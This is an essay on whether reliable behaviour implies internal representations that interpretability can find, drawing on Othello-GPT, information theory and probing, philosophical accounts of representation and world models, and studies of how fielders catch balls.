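# Does reliable behaviour imply an internal representation that interpretability can find?

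## The inference from behaviour to representation

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI models. Much of it relies on the argument that if a system reliably gets some feature of the world right, then something inside the system must stand for that feature. A feature here is a property of the world or of the input that can take different values, such as the colour of the disc on one square of a board. Psychologists and philosophers of mind were using this argument long before there were language models. Its conclusion is true in some cases, but the argument combines several claims that need different evidence.

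A good example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, each written only as a list of squares. The model was given no board, rules or colours, and had only to continue the list. On games outside its training data, its top choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and retrained the model on the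 rest.

Whether a move is legal depends on where the black and white discs lie at that moment, and the list of moves doesn't state that. So it is very natural to think that the model must somehow "know" the board. Spelled out, with Z for the feature in question, the thought has four steps:

1. The system tracks Z: its behaviour varies with Z as the task requires, over a stated range of conditions.
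2. The system's internal states carry information about Z: knowing those states reduces uncertainty about Z.
3. Some internal state represents Z: it carries information about Z, and the system uses it, because of that information, to produce behaviour concerning Z.
4. Available methods can find that state.

### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The calculation is done in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes them on. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. Training starts from random weights. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the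 error.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and names of squares in Othello-GPT. Each position in the sequence has its own list of numbers, or vector. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small feedforward network works on each position separately. The running vector at a position is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and it carries information between layers. After the last layer, the model turns the last position's vector into a score for every possible next token. Othello-GPT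 has eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and large models are far bigger but have the same basic design.

Othello-GPT's training procedure includes no board. It rewards correct outputs but does not specify how the model should be organised internally, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it represents anything like a board.

There are also practical reasons to look for an internal representation. A model's answers are what its training rewarded, so it would be useful to check them against an internal state that shows what the model takes to be true. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a language model that answers YES every time it is asked whether a conclusion follows from premises, and so scores exactly 50%. Yet a linear classifier trained on the model's layer-18 activations, using only arguments of other logical forms, separates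 valid conclusions from sabotaged ones with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it rates the valid one higher 96% of the time when given one of each. The paper then examines how much of this gap requires internal access, and states that the knowledge is not hidden.

A model's internals might also help explain failures. An agent moving through a grid can miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore decodes a map of the grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and judges the agent's moves against that map instead of the true one. This comparison reveals little about the agent unless the agent acts on the decoded map, so steps 3 and 4 need their own support.

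### Degrees of tracking

How much anyone can conclude from step 1 depends on how demanding the tracking is, and most obviously on the range of conditions over which it holds. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls behaviour robust when small changes in the surrounding conditions don't upset it, including changes the system never meets. There is no universal threshold for robustness. Yetman's example is BERT, an earlier language model from Google, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT had picked up the rule that a sentence entails anything built out of its own words, so that "the dog chased the cat" entails "the cat chased the dog". The rule works well on common test sets, where BERT's answers vary with entailment as they should, but the answers stop doing so on test sets designed to break the rule.

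It also matters whether Z is visible in the present input. A machine that steers towards a lamp can rely on its current light-sensor reading alone. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, called problems "representation-hungry" when they concern things that are absent or abstract, and philosophers still use the term. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, recounts that critics of internal representations have tried several ways of handling such cases without convincing the other side. Othello-GPT deals with both kinds of feature. Apart from the four centre squares, which start full, a square is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list of moves, so occupancy is almost visible in the input. The colour of a disc is harder to read from the list, because the disc may have flipped several times since a player put it down.

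We can also ask how the system would have behaved had Z been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick based an account of knowledge on this kind of test. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *philosophical explanations*, a belief tracks the truth if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. The same test can be applied to behaviour without assuming that the system has beliefs. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) gives a chess-playing language model the opening moves of a game and the starting square of the next move, say f1, where a white bishop stands. The model has to supply the square where the piece lands. If it answers g1, the next square on the same row, it has apparently not accounted for the piece being a bishop, since bishops move diagonally. If it answers g2, it has not accounted for the pawn already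 there. One could then vary the earlier moves so that a different piece stands on f1, and see whether the model's answers change accordingly. A model that passes many such tests tracks the board in a much stronger sense than one whose moves happen to be legal in familiar openings.

### What follows for free

If a system tracks Z, even weakly, Step 2 follows from information theory without further assumptions. The entropy of a variable is the average surprise on learning its value, measured in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information of two variables Z and A, written I(Z;A), is the entropy of Z minus the entropy Z still has once A is known. It is zero if Z and A are independent.

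Let X be the input, H the activations and A the action. The path from the feature to the behaviour is then a chain:

Z → X → H → A

The chain means that, given the input, the activations reveal nothing further about Z, and that, given the activations, neither does the action. (The arrows need not be causes. In Othello the moves determine the board, and the condition holds all the same.) For any such chain, the data-processing inequality holds:

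I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;H) ≤ I(Z;X)

Processing can preserve or lose information about Z, but cannot create it. Any information about Z in the action was therefore already in the activations, and any in the activations was already in the input.

If a disc is black or white with equal probability, its colour Z has one bit of entropy. If the system's behaviour reveals the colour every time, I(Z;A) is one bit, and the activations and the input must each carry that bit too. If the behaviour matches the colour 90% of the time, with errors equally common for both colours, the action carries about 0.53 bits of information about the colour, and the activations carry at least as much.

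The inequality shows that a layer carries information about Z, but not that the layer has computed Z. Suppose the input is two independent fair coin tosses, and Z is whether they differ. Imagine a network whose first layer copies the two results and whose later layers compare them and always answer correctly. By the inequality, the first layer must carry one full bit about Z, and it does, because anyone who sees both results can work out Z. But either copied result on its own carries no information about Z, and nothing in that layer has compared the two yet.

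For the inequality to hold, H must include everything through which the input can reach the output. Halfway up a transformer, that means the residual stream at every position, because attention in later layers can still fetch information from earlier tokens. The inequality does not apply to any single neuron, or to one position in a middle layer.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for transformers. If the weights start from an ordinary random distribution and the network's components are smooth in a certain mathematical sense, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final vector at the last position, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. One can construct exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. Nikolaou and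 colleagues found no such collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models, and their algorithm recovered the exact input text from the activations of one layer.

So the activations lose no information, and I(Z;H) equals I(Z;X) for every feature Z, including features that have no influence on the model's behaviour. This also holds for networks with random weights. An untrained Othello-GPT outputs an illegal move nine times in ten, but if it meets the theorem's conditions, its activations carry as much information about the board as the trained model's. Step 2 can therefore hold without step 1, and on its own it gives no reason to believe step 3.

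### Where the dispute lies

Researchers who study language ran into this problem with their usual tool, the probe, a small model that learns to predict a feature from another model's activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if probing means measuring mutual information, searching BERT for grammar is pointless, because we already know that the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about a word's part of speech in eleven languages, and compared this with a baseline that sees the word without its sentence. BERT did slightly worse than the baseline in six of the languages, including Turkish, where the gap was 4.2% of the total uncertainty. This would be impossible for the true quantities, but a real probe learns from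 limited data, so its results partly reflect how easily a learner can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that the field study this "ease of extraction" directly, but left others to define it.

*Conditional probing* (2021) accepts the data-processing inequality but concludes that mutual information was never the right target, because a network does useful work on its input and a good measure should reflect that work. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure of information for an agent that has to learn from finite data, and proves that the inequality fails for this measure, so processing can make a signal more informative to such an agent. This seems the right direction, because under mutual information no representation could contain more information about the Othello board than the raw list of moves, even though the board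 still has to be worked out from that list.

That leaves the third and fourth steps. Yetman uses the case of Maha to argue against moving too quickly to step 3. Maha is driving home from work when her partner rings and asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, but she could also have tried every route in turn, or followed a habit, such as taking every right turn, that happens to lead to the school in that neighbourhood. We can't tell which from her success, and failure wouldn't rule out a map, since someone with a perfect map can meet a closed road. Yetman concludes that no behaviour is enough by itself to diagnose a representation.

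Behaviour can still rule out some explanations. Yetman seems right to take the performance of the Othello-GPT trained without a quarter of the possible games as strong evidence against a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with its output. Another rival explanation is the "bag of heuristics", which Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes as a great many disconnected rules of thumb, each right only in some situations, whose combined effect is mostly correct. Such rules can cover games the model has never seen, so good performance on new games doesn't rule them out.

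Step 4 can go wrong in both directions. A powerful probe may succeed by computing the variable itself. As *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* points out, if Othello-GPT's activations were only a compressed copy of the move list, a strong enough probe could unpack the list and compute the board from it. A probe may also miss a representation that exists. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a language model chose competently between two actions, but a probe for one of the variables behind the choice reached a paired accuracy of only 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, but none of its internals, reached 0.195. Further checks showed that the probe was insensitive to the identities of the task's labels, so its failure did not prove that the model had no internal representation of the variable.

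## Carrying information, following a rule and representing

A probe can also fail because there is no state to find. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who heard the designer of one chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that program's queen around the board, since a queen that comes out early is easy to attack. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program, at any level, meant "I should get my queen out early".

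Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what such a remark describes if the system contains no explicit statement of it. He cautions that what matters is what the system builds while it runs, which the text of the program may not show. For example, a program might have a general rule to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, the running system will construct the goal of deploying its queen, although its code contains no reference to queens. The same caution applies to a neural network's weights and activations. Cummins therefore assumes that the chess program never constructs such a goal, even while it runs.

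The designer may then have meant only that the program behaves as if it had the goal. Cummins is more interested in the possibility that the information is in the system and helps explain how it plays, although no state in the system has that content. He calls this inexplicit information. He lets it include false information, as he must here, because the advice about the queen is bad.

### Information that no state expresses

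A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Whenever it is checking capacitors, the power supply must be fine. The program doesn't need to record this in memory, because it could not have reached the capacitor check otherwise. Cummins calls such information control-implicit, and thinks that almost every computer program relies on it.

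The queen could come out early for a similar reason. Suppose the chess program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move with anything else, which seems a good way to keep the queen at home. Suppose also that the programmer wrote the routine that scores moves with the later stages of the game in mind, so it rewards aggression. The opening offers few aggressive moves, so moves with the less valuable pieces score badly and the program gets to the queen far too soon, without ever representing early queen deployment as a goal.

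Information can also lie partly in the environment. Cummins imagines writing directions from your house to his, using only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions don't state where he lives, and even if you knew your own address, you couldn't work it out from them without following them through the streets or on a detailed map. If you also had directions to Paul's house, you couldn't tell from the two sets alone whether Cummins and Paul live in the same place. Yet the directions carry information about where Cummins lives, because you could rightly complain if they led you to the bus depot. He calls this domain-implicit information.

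In the chess version, the opponents take the place of the streets. The program has some fairly weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Strong opponents exploit them in much the same way each time, until the program can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. Nothing in the tactics concerns the queen, and Cummins remarks that if anyone has the goal of getting the queen out, it is the opponent.

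The remaining possibility is that the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that even this program believes it should deploy its queen early, though it looks like the clearest case of such a belief. He argues that the program executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when pulled. He grants that the computer may store the program on a disk, but then the interpreter, a separate piece of software that runs the program, reads the stored rule. The chess program itself has no access to it.

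These programs might look the same to someone watching ordinary games, but they would respond differently to changes. With a better scoring routine, the program that runs out of acceptable moves would no longer bring its queen out early. The program with poor tactics would not bring its queen out early against opponents too weak to exploit those tactics. The program with the direct instruction would do so whatever the opponent did.

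The program may still represent a great deal. Cummins contrasts the queen rule with the instruction "if the opponent has moved, update the current position". Executing this instruction creates a stored record of where the pieces stand. Other parts of the program can read the record, reason from it and, if the program learns, check it against evidence. So the program represents the position, and represents that it is early in the game, but it executes the rule that connects this with the queen without representing that rule. The question of whether the program has internal representations is therefore too coarse, and we have to ask about one feature at a time.

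The position changes from move to move, so a researcher could collect many positions and train a probe to read them from the program's memory. But the queen rule is the same in every game the program plays. Within that program, the rule therefore has zero entropy, no state can carry mutual information about it, and a researcher would have no varying labels to train a probe on.

A system that acts on stored rules must follow some rules without representing them, so reliably following a rule does not imply representing it. As Cummins notes, storing a rule in memory does not execute it; something must still act on it. If acting on a stored rule always required another stored rule, the system would never start.

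The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A computer keeps a number that shows which instruction it is executing, and an engineer who read that number while the circuit-testing program was running could infer that the power supply is fine. In a sense the number carries that information, and the program's behaviour depends on it. But no other part of the program can look up the fact and reason from it, as it could with the stored chess position. Cummins's categories also fit neural networks only loosely. A standard transformer runs its layers in the same order on every input, so it has no exact counterpart to control passing from one instruction to another.

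### What makes a state a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation. Landau and Keren (2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*) think this usage is productive for engineering but can't support stronger claims about what a model represents. On this usage, step 3 of the inference is true of every neural network, even one that has only memorised a table, because every network has intermediate states that affect its output.

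Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, complains that cognitive science, too, now uses "representation" for almost anything that an input activates and that plays some mediating part in the processing. He suspects that incentives are partly to blame. Many researchers define cognition as the processing of representations, so a theory without any would not count as a theory of cognition, which has given people who model the mind with neural networks a reason to find representations in them. Ramsey sees nothing recognisably representational in a node that passes activation along. He wants claims about representation to be hypotheses that could turn out false and that compete with other explanations of the same ability.

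Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately defends a broad use of the word "representation". One example is the female cricket, which finds a singing male without building a model of its surroundings. Its tracheal tube is specially suited to the frequency of its own species' song, and each burst of song sets off another episode of turning and walking. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that the cricket relies on nothing really worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer argues that any intelligent system must obtain and use information about its environment, and that whatever conveys information is a representation of some sort, though often a tacit one. This is partly a choice of words, but if Spitzer is right, reliable behaviour implies representation almost by definition, and we would need another word for states that a researcher could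 find and read.

Yetman shares Ramsey's worry and proposes four conditions. Together they are enough for an internal state R of a system to represent a feature Z:

1. Information: R carries information about Z.
2. Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
3. Behaviour: exploiting it enables the system's robust behaviour concerning Z.
4. Role: R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

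Yetman's main example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets because its lines correspond to them. A driver can exploit this information if she can steer by the map, but not if she can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map satisfies the behaviour condition if steering by it enables her to find her way from many starting points, despite the usual small disturbances. The word "enables" is deliberately weak, since her glasses also enable her to navigate.

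The role condition excludes information that the map carries but the driver doesn't use. One could learn something from the map about the ink at the factory that printed it and about the conventions of modern map-making. But the driver does nothing that concerns ink supplies, so the map doesn't represent them for her. Similarly, under this condition a network doesn't represent a feature just because its activations carry information about it.

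Yetman does not claim that the four conditions are necessary, and doubts that anyone can give a full analysis of the concept of representation. A state that meets all four is a representation, but a state that fails one of them might still count as a representation on another account.

Under these conditions, whether information counts as represented can depend on the range of cases considered as well as on the mechanism. If Cummins's directions are a single sheet for one house, the house's location never varies, so nothing in the sheet can vary with it. But suppose a courier firm gives its driver a new sheet for each delivery. The sheet then varies with the customer's location, the driver relies on it, and changing one "left" to "right" would send her somewhere else. As long as the streets stay the same, the sheets seem to meet all four conditions, although none of them states an address.

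### Being able to get it wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out criteria for representation specifically in language models. She divides a network at some layer, so that the lower part turns each input into activations and the upper part turns these into an output. For a given task, the activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

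Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. For that to be true, BERT's activations must generally carry information about parts of speech, and in this case they must lead the upper layers to treat "waltzes" as a verb. If they carried no such information, BERT would be failing to represent the word's part of speech rather than misrepresenting it. Harding's test is to change the activations so that they indicate a noun, leave everything else alone as far as possible, and see whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

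Mutual information can't provide this notion of error. If a state matches the colour of a disc 90% of the time, the amount of information it carries doesn't make the other 10% of cases mistakes. We could also describe the state as a perfectly accurate indicator of some messier feature that coincides with the colour 90% of the time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In Landau and Keren's version, a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog also occurs when they see a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents dog-or-horse-in-poor-light and is never wrong.

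The most common solution appeals to function. On this view, the state represents dogs because evolution or learning preserved it for guiding behaviour towards dogs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training can do the same for a language model, since it keeps weights that reduce prediction error much as natural selection keeps traits that improve fitness. They don't think it matters that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random. Harding avoids the question by stipulating the task in advance and defining errors relative to it.

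Theories based on history have their own well-known problem. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of a person. The copy would behave just like the original, but nothing in it would have evolved or been learned, so on a strictly historical theory its states would represent nothing. Landau and Keren favour a reply by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that the copy has no settled representations at first but thinks it can acquire them as it learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Trained networks already have a history of learning from feedback.

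Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the definition. Harding includes it because she wants representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes, but Yetman replies that representations don't explain either on their own. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, while one who uses only highways will do well with a map that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because having a map of Toronto should help to explain how someone gets between any two points in the city. Herrmann and Levinstein also find the misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), where they ask what it would take for a state to be a belief.

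Harding and Yetman disagree less than they seem to, since Harding requires only that error be possible and Yetman's own examples include maps that are mostly wrong. Interpretability researchers have a good practical reason to keep looking for errors, whether or not they belong in the definition of representation. If a state is a model's record of some feature, then when the model makes a mistake about that feature, the state should sometimes be wrong in a way that fits the mistake. Researchers assume this when they judge an agent's moves in a grid against the map they decode from its activations. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that most interpretability work doesn't deal with misrepresentation.

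### A definition of a world model

"World model" can mean either an internal encoding of an environment's current state or a predictor of how that state will change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define the first sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and leave the effects of actions to later work. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world W is a real living room, the input X is what the camera records, H is the network's activations at some layer, and the output Y goes to the motors. The candidate world model M is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan.

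Let α be the process of observation that turns the world into input, and f₁ the part of the network that turns input into activations. Let φ be the function that reduces the real room to the floor plan. Then the layer contains the world model M if there is a function g that reads M off the activations and agrees with φ:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), for every state w of the world

g and φ must each belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, these might be weighted sums, as in a linear probe, or the value of one neuron. For φ, they might be descriptions that a person can understand. Without this restriction, any function of the activations would count as a model of something under the definition.

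Even with simple functions, a network can meet the definition for uninteresting reasons. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore add further conditions to make sure that a world model is nontrivial, meaning that it doesn't just follow from the data or the task:

- A world model is learned if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input X.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function can read M from the output Y.
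- It is causal if M determines some aspect of the output that varies. If M determines the whole output, it is causally complete.

The network that compares two coin tosses receives heads as 1 and tails as 0. Let M be 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. The first layer, which only copies the tosses, carries a full bit of information about M, but no weighted sum can read M from it. For any weighted sum, even with a constant added, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the values at (0,1) and (1,0). For M, those totals are 0 and 2. So the first layer contains no world model in this sense, which seems right. If a later layer compares the tosses and stores the answer in one neuron that fixes the output, that layer contains a world model that is learned and causally complete. But the model isn't emergent, because M is the network's output, and we would expect to find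 the answer to the task just before the end.

The requirement that a representation be learned is easy to overlook. With a standard encoding of the list of Othello moves, a weighted sum of the input shows which squares are occupied, so a probe that finds occupied squares in Othello-GPT has not found a learned world model. The colours of the discs are a much better test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have the same worry about Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that simple probes can extract geographical facts from a language model's activations. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so more work is needed to show that the language models learned theirs.

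Their example of causality comes from Radford and colleagues, who trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to indicate very accurately whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed it at one value the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. The neuron is a causal world model of the reviewer's attitude, though not a causally complete one, since attitude alone generally doesn't determine the next character. (A later study has questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction.)

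Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that perfect performance does not imply a world model. A program could give the state of a tic-tac-toe board after any sequence of moves by looking the sequence up in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They also allow the equation to hold only approximately. In that case a network may use a world model together with miscellaneous heuristics, and the model explains only part of its behaviour. They expect the world models in general-purpose systems to be local, meaning that each operates only on inputs about a certain subject.

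These conditions serve a different purpose from Yetman's. Yetman counts a map as a representation if the driver steers by it, whether she drew it herself or was given it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg care who drew the map because they want to know what training has added to the data. An internal state can therefore be a representation without being a learned world model, and experimenters who report either should say which they have tested.

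### Whether useful prediction is enough

Cummins and Yetman look for something inside the system, but Dennett's own view of belief requires much less. Goldstein and Levinstein call it interpretationism, and name Dennett and Davidson as its leading defenders. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained in terms of beliefs and desires. The nature of its internal states is not directly relevant. According to representationalism, the opposing view defended by Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system that believes something must have an internal state that represents what is believed and plays the right causal role.

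Interpretationism has a good deal in its favour. People attributed beliefs to each other, and predicted each other's behaviour very well, long before anyone knew about neurons. It would be odd if a discovery about how brains store information could show all those attributions to be false. In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett recalls W. V. Quine's view that talk of belief is indispensable in daily life but can't straightforwardly be turned into real science, and adds that many philosophers who otherwise agree on little have agreed with this. The designer's remark about the queen fits that picture, because it compressed a lot of complicated computation into a short sentence that helped people beat the program.

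Interpretationism also sets a demanding condition for belief, since a system's behaviour has to be stable enough for attributing beliefs to explain it. A language model may answer quite differently when someone rewords a question slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They think a model could have internal representations and still behave too erratically to count as having beliefs.

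Realists reply that a good prediction doesn't establish what caused the behaviour. Cummins thinks it is plainly incorrect to say that a program believes it should deploy its queen early if it only executes an instruction to do so, though he agrees that describing a system by information it doesn't represent is common and useful. A belief can serve as a premise in reasoning, and can change when there is evidence against it. This program has no such belief to revise, so even if it lost every game in which its queen came out early, a programmer would have to rewrite the rule. Dennett's standard is enough for someone who only wants to win the game, but the realists seem to have the better case for anyone who wants to explain or repair a system, because the same successful prediction is compatible with several mechanisms that need different repairs.

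Whether reliable behaviour implies an internal representation depends partly on what "the system represents Z" means. For an interpretationist, it means only that treating the system as having beliefs about Z predicts its behaviour well. Sufficiently rich and stable tracking of Z is then enough, and interpretability has nothing left to find. Theorems that describe a competent agent as if it had beliefs support claims of this kind. For a realist, the phrase means that the system has an inner state with the right role, and tracking alone doesn't establish that. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the realist claim to be easier to settle for language models than the interpretationist one, because behavioural evidence about these models is limited while researchers can inspect every activation.

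Other questions have the same answer on either view, such as whether a simple probe can read the feature from a given layer, and whether changing what it reads changes the behaviour in the expected way. Someone who hopes to catch a model's mistakes by reading its activations needs a state to read, whichever theory of belief is right. The designer in Dennett's story could predict the early queen moves very well, but could not have stopped them by finding the goal in the program's memory and deleting it.

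## Catching a ball and steering without predicting the target

Cummins made up most of his examples, but researchers have closely measured something similar in people who run to catch a ball. A ball goes up about 45 metres from a good fielder, who is at the landing point when it comes down about three seconds later. The fielder's final position therefore tracks the landing point. One possible explanation is that the fielder predicts early in the flight where the ball will land and runs there.

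Predicting where the ball will land would be a hard calculation. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) compares three balls launched at 45° towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. The first lands 5 metres in front of the fielder, the second reaches him and the third lands 5 metres behind. After 840 milliseconds the balls' paths have hardly separated, yet by then the fielders in the paper's experiment had set off in the right direction on 74% of catches. A fielder also has only rough estimates of the launch speed and angle, and air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%.

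### A rule that leaves out the landing point

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a simpler method. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball starts and finishes at the fielder's eye level. It travels horizontally at a constant speed v_x and comes down after a time T. With g for the acceleration due to gravity, its height at time t is

height = (g/2)·t·(T − t)

For someone standing at the landing point, the horizontal distance to the ball is v_x·(T − t). The tangent of the elevation angle α, the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, is the height divided by this distance. T − t cancels, leaving

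tan α = g·t/(2·v_x)

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, about 0.33 per second if v_x is 15 metres per second. From anywhere else along the ball's line of flight, the rise speeds up or slows down. Here are the values for a ball that lands 45 metres away after three seconds:

| Where the fielder stands | tan α after 1 s | tan α after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m too far back | 0.28 | 0.49 |
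| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 5 m too far forward | 0.39 | 0.98 |

A fielder who is too far back sees the tangent rise by 0.28 in the first second and only 0.21 in the next, so should run forward. One who is too far forward sees it rise by 0.39 and then 0.59, so should run back.

A running fielder can use the same fact. Suppose the fielder runs so that tan α always equals c·t, where c is whatever rate the tangent started with. Dividing the height by the tangent gives the horizontal gap between fielder and ball:

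gap = g·(T − t)/(2c)

Whatever the value of c, this gap closes at t = T, when the ball comes down. The fielder doesn't need to know T, g or the landing point. In the example, someone who starts 5 metres too far back jogs forward at 1.67 metres per second and covers the 5 metres in three seconds. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation, because the fielder changes speed to cancel any acceleration in the tangent.

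The method still works with air resistance, although the algebra no longer holds. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006), in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, explain that any strategy works if it lets the angle keep increasing without reaching 90°. As the ball drops to eye level, the angle must fall to zero unless the horizontal gap between fielder and ball closes at the same moment, so a fielder who keeps the angle from falling must meet the ball. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has popularised a simpler version, the gaze heuristic, which is to run so that the angle stays constant. This works once the ball is on its way down, but while the ball is still rising, the fielder would have to outrun it to keep the angle constant.

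### What fielders do

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional soccer player, while a bowling machine fired about 50 balls at each. The balls landed unpredictably, up to about 10 metres in front of or behind the catcher's starting position. They calculated the elevation angle throughout each run from the film, then tested a sample of 42 successful catches. The acceleration of the tangent of this angle differed reliably from zero in only three of them.

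The fielders were also still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. When the machine launched balls more steeply, so that they stayed in the air longer, the fielders ran more slowly. Someone who knew where the ball was going would presumably get there early and wait, to be safe.

This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out prediction. A fielder who predicted the landing point and ran at a steady speed to arrive at the same time as the ball would also see the tangent rise at a constant rate, at least without air resistance. To separate the two explanations, experimenters have to make the ball move in a way the fielder could not have predicted.

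Virtual reality lets researchers test players with balls that move in ways real balls can't. In an experiment by Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (Brown University, 2010), twelve varsity baseball and softball players wore headsets and ran after virtual balls. Even when the balls followed physically impossible paths, the players ran forward or backward to cancel the optical acceleration. In *How soccer players head the ball*, McLeod, Reed and colleagues switched a virtual ball in mid-flight from a nearly parabolic path to a straight line, which made the rate of change of its elevation angle jump. One reaction time later, the players changed speed in the direction that brought the rate back to roughly its earlier value.

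The rule also explains some mistakes. A very high hit over the infield can have so much backspin that the ball almost stops moving horizontally near the top of its path, or even makes a loop. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008, *Paradoxical pop-ups*) calculated such paths and simulated a fielder who follows the rule. The simulated fielder ran too far forward on one path and had to lurch back at the end, and on another went back, then forward, then back again. Former major-league infielders confirmed that this matched their experience.

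The optical rule may not fully explain how fielders catch a ball. In *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025), volunteers ran towards virtual balls under normal gravity and under gravity 10% weaker or stronger. The changes in gravity shifted their running paths in ways that the rule failed to reproduce, even with extra adjustable parameters. The paths were better reproduced by a model that combines visual angles with assumed values for gravity and the ball's size. This model estimates where and when the ball will land, and updates the estimate as the fielder moves. Under normal gravity the two models predict almost the same paths, which helps explain why earlier experiments favoured the simpler optical rule.

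The task may have encouraged prediction, though, because the ball vanished after 90% of its flight and participants were told to head for where it would land and press a button when it arrived. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, also conclude that people don't use optical acceleration to judge whether a ball is out of reach, so fielders must have some other way of telling. Real fielders may well predict to some extent. But the mathematics shows that a system can reliably reach the landing point without predicting it, so tracking the landing point doesn't imply representing it.

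### What a search for the landing point would find

Suppose a researcher could record the entire nervous system of a fielder who uses only the optical rule. The fielder needs some signal for whether the rise of the tangent is speeding up or slowing down, so a search for that signal should succeed. The signal also indicates whether the ball will land in front of or behind the fielder, and on Yetman's conditions it arguably represents that too. But the fielder doesn't need a state that represents the landing point, so a search for one could find nothing.

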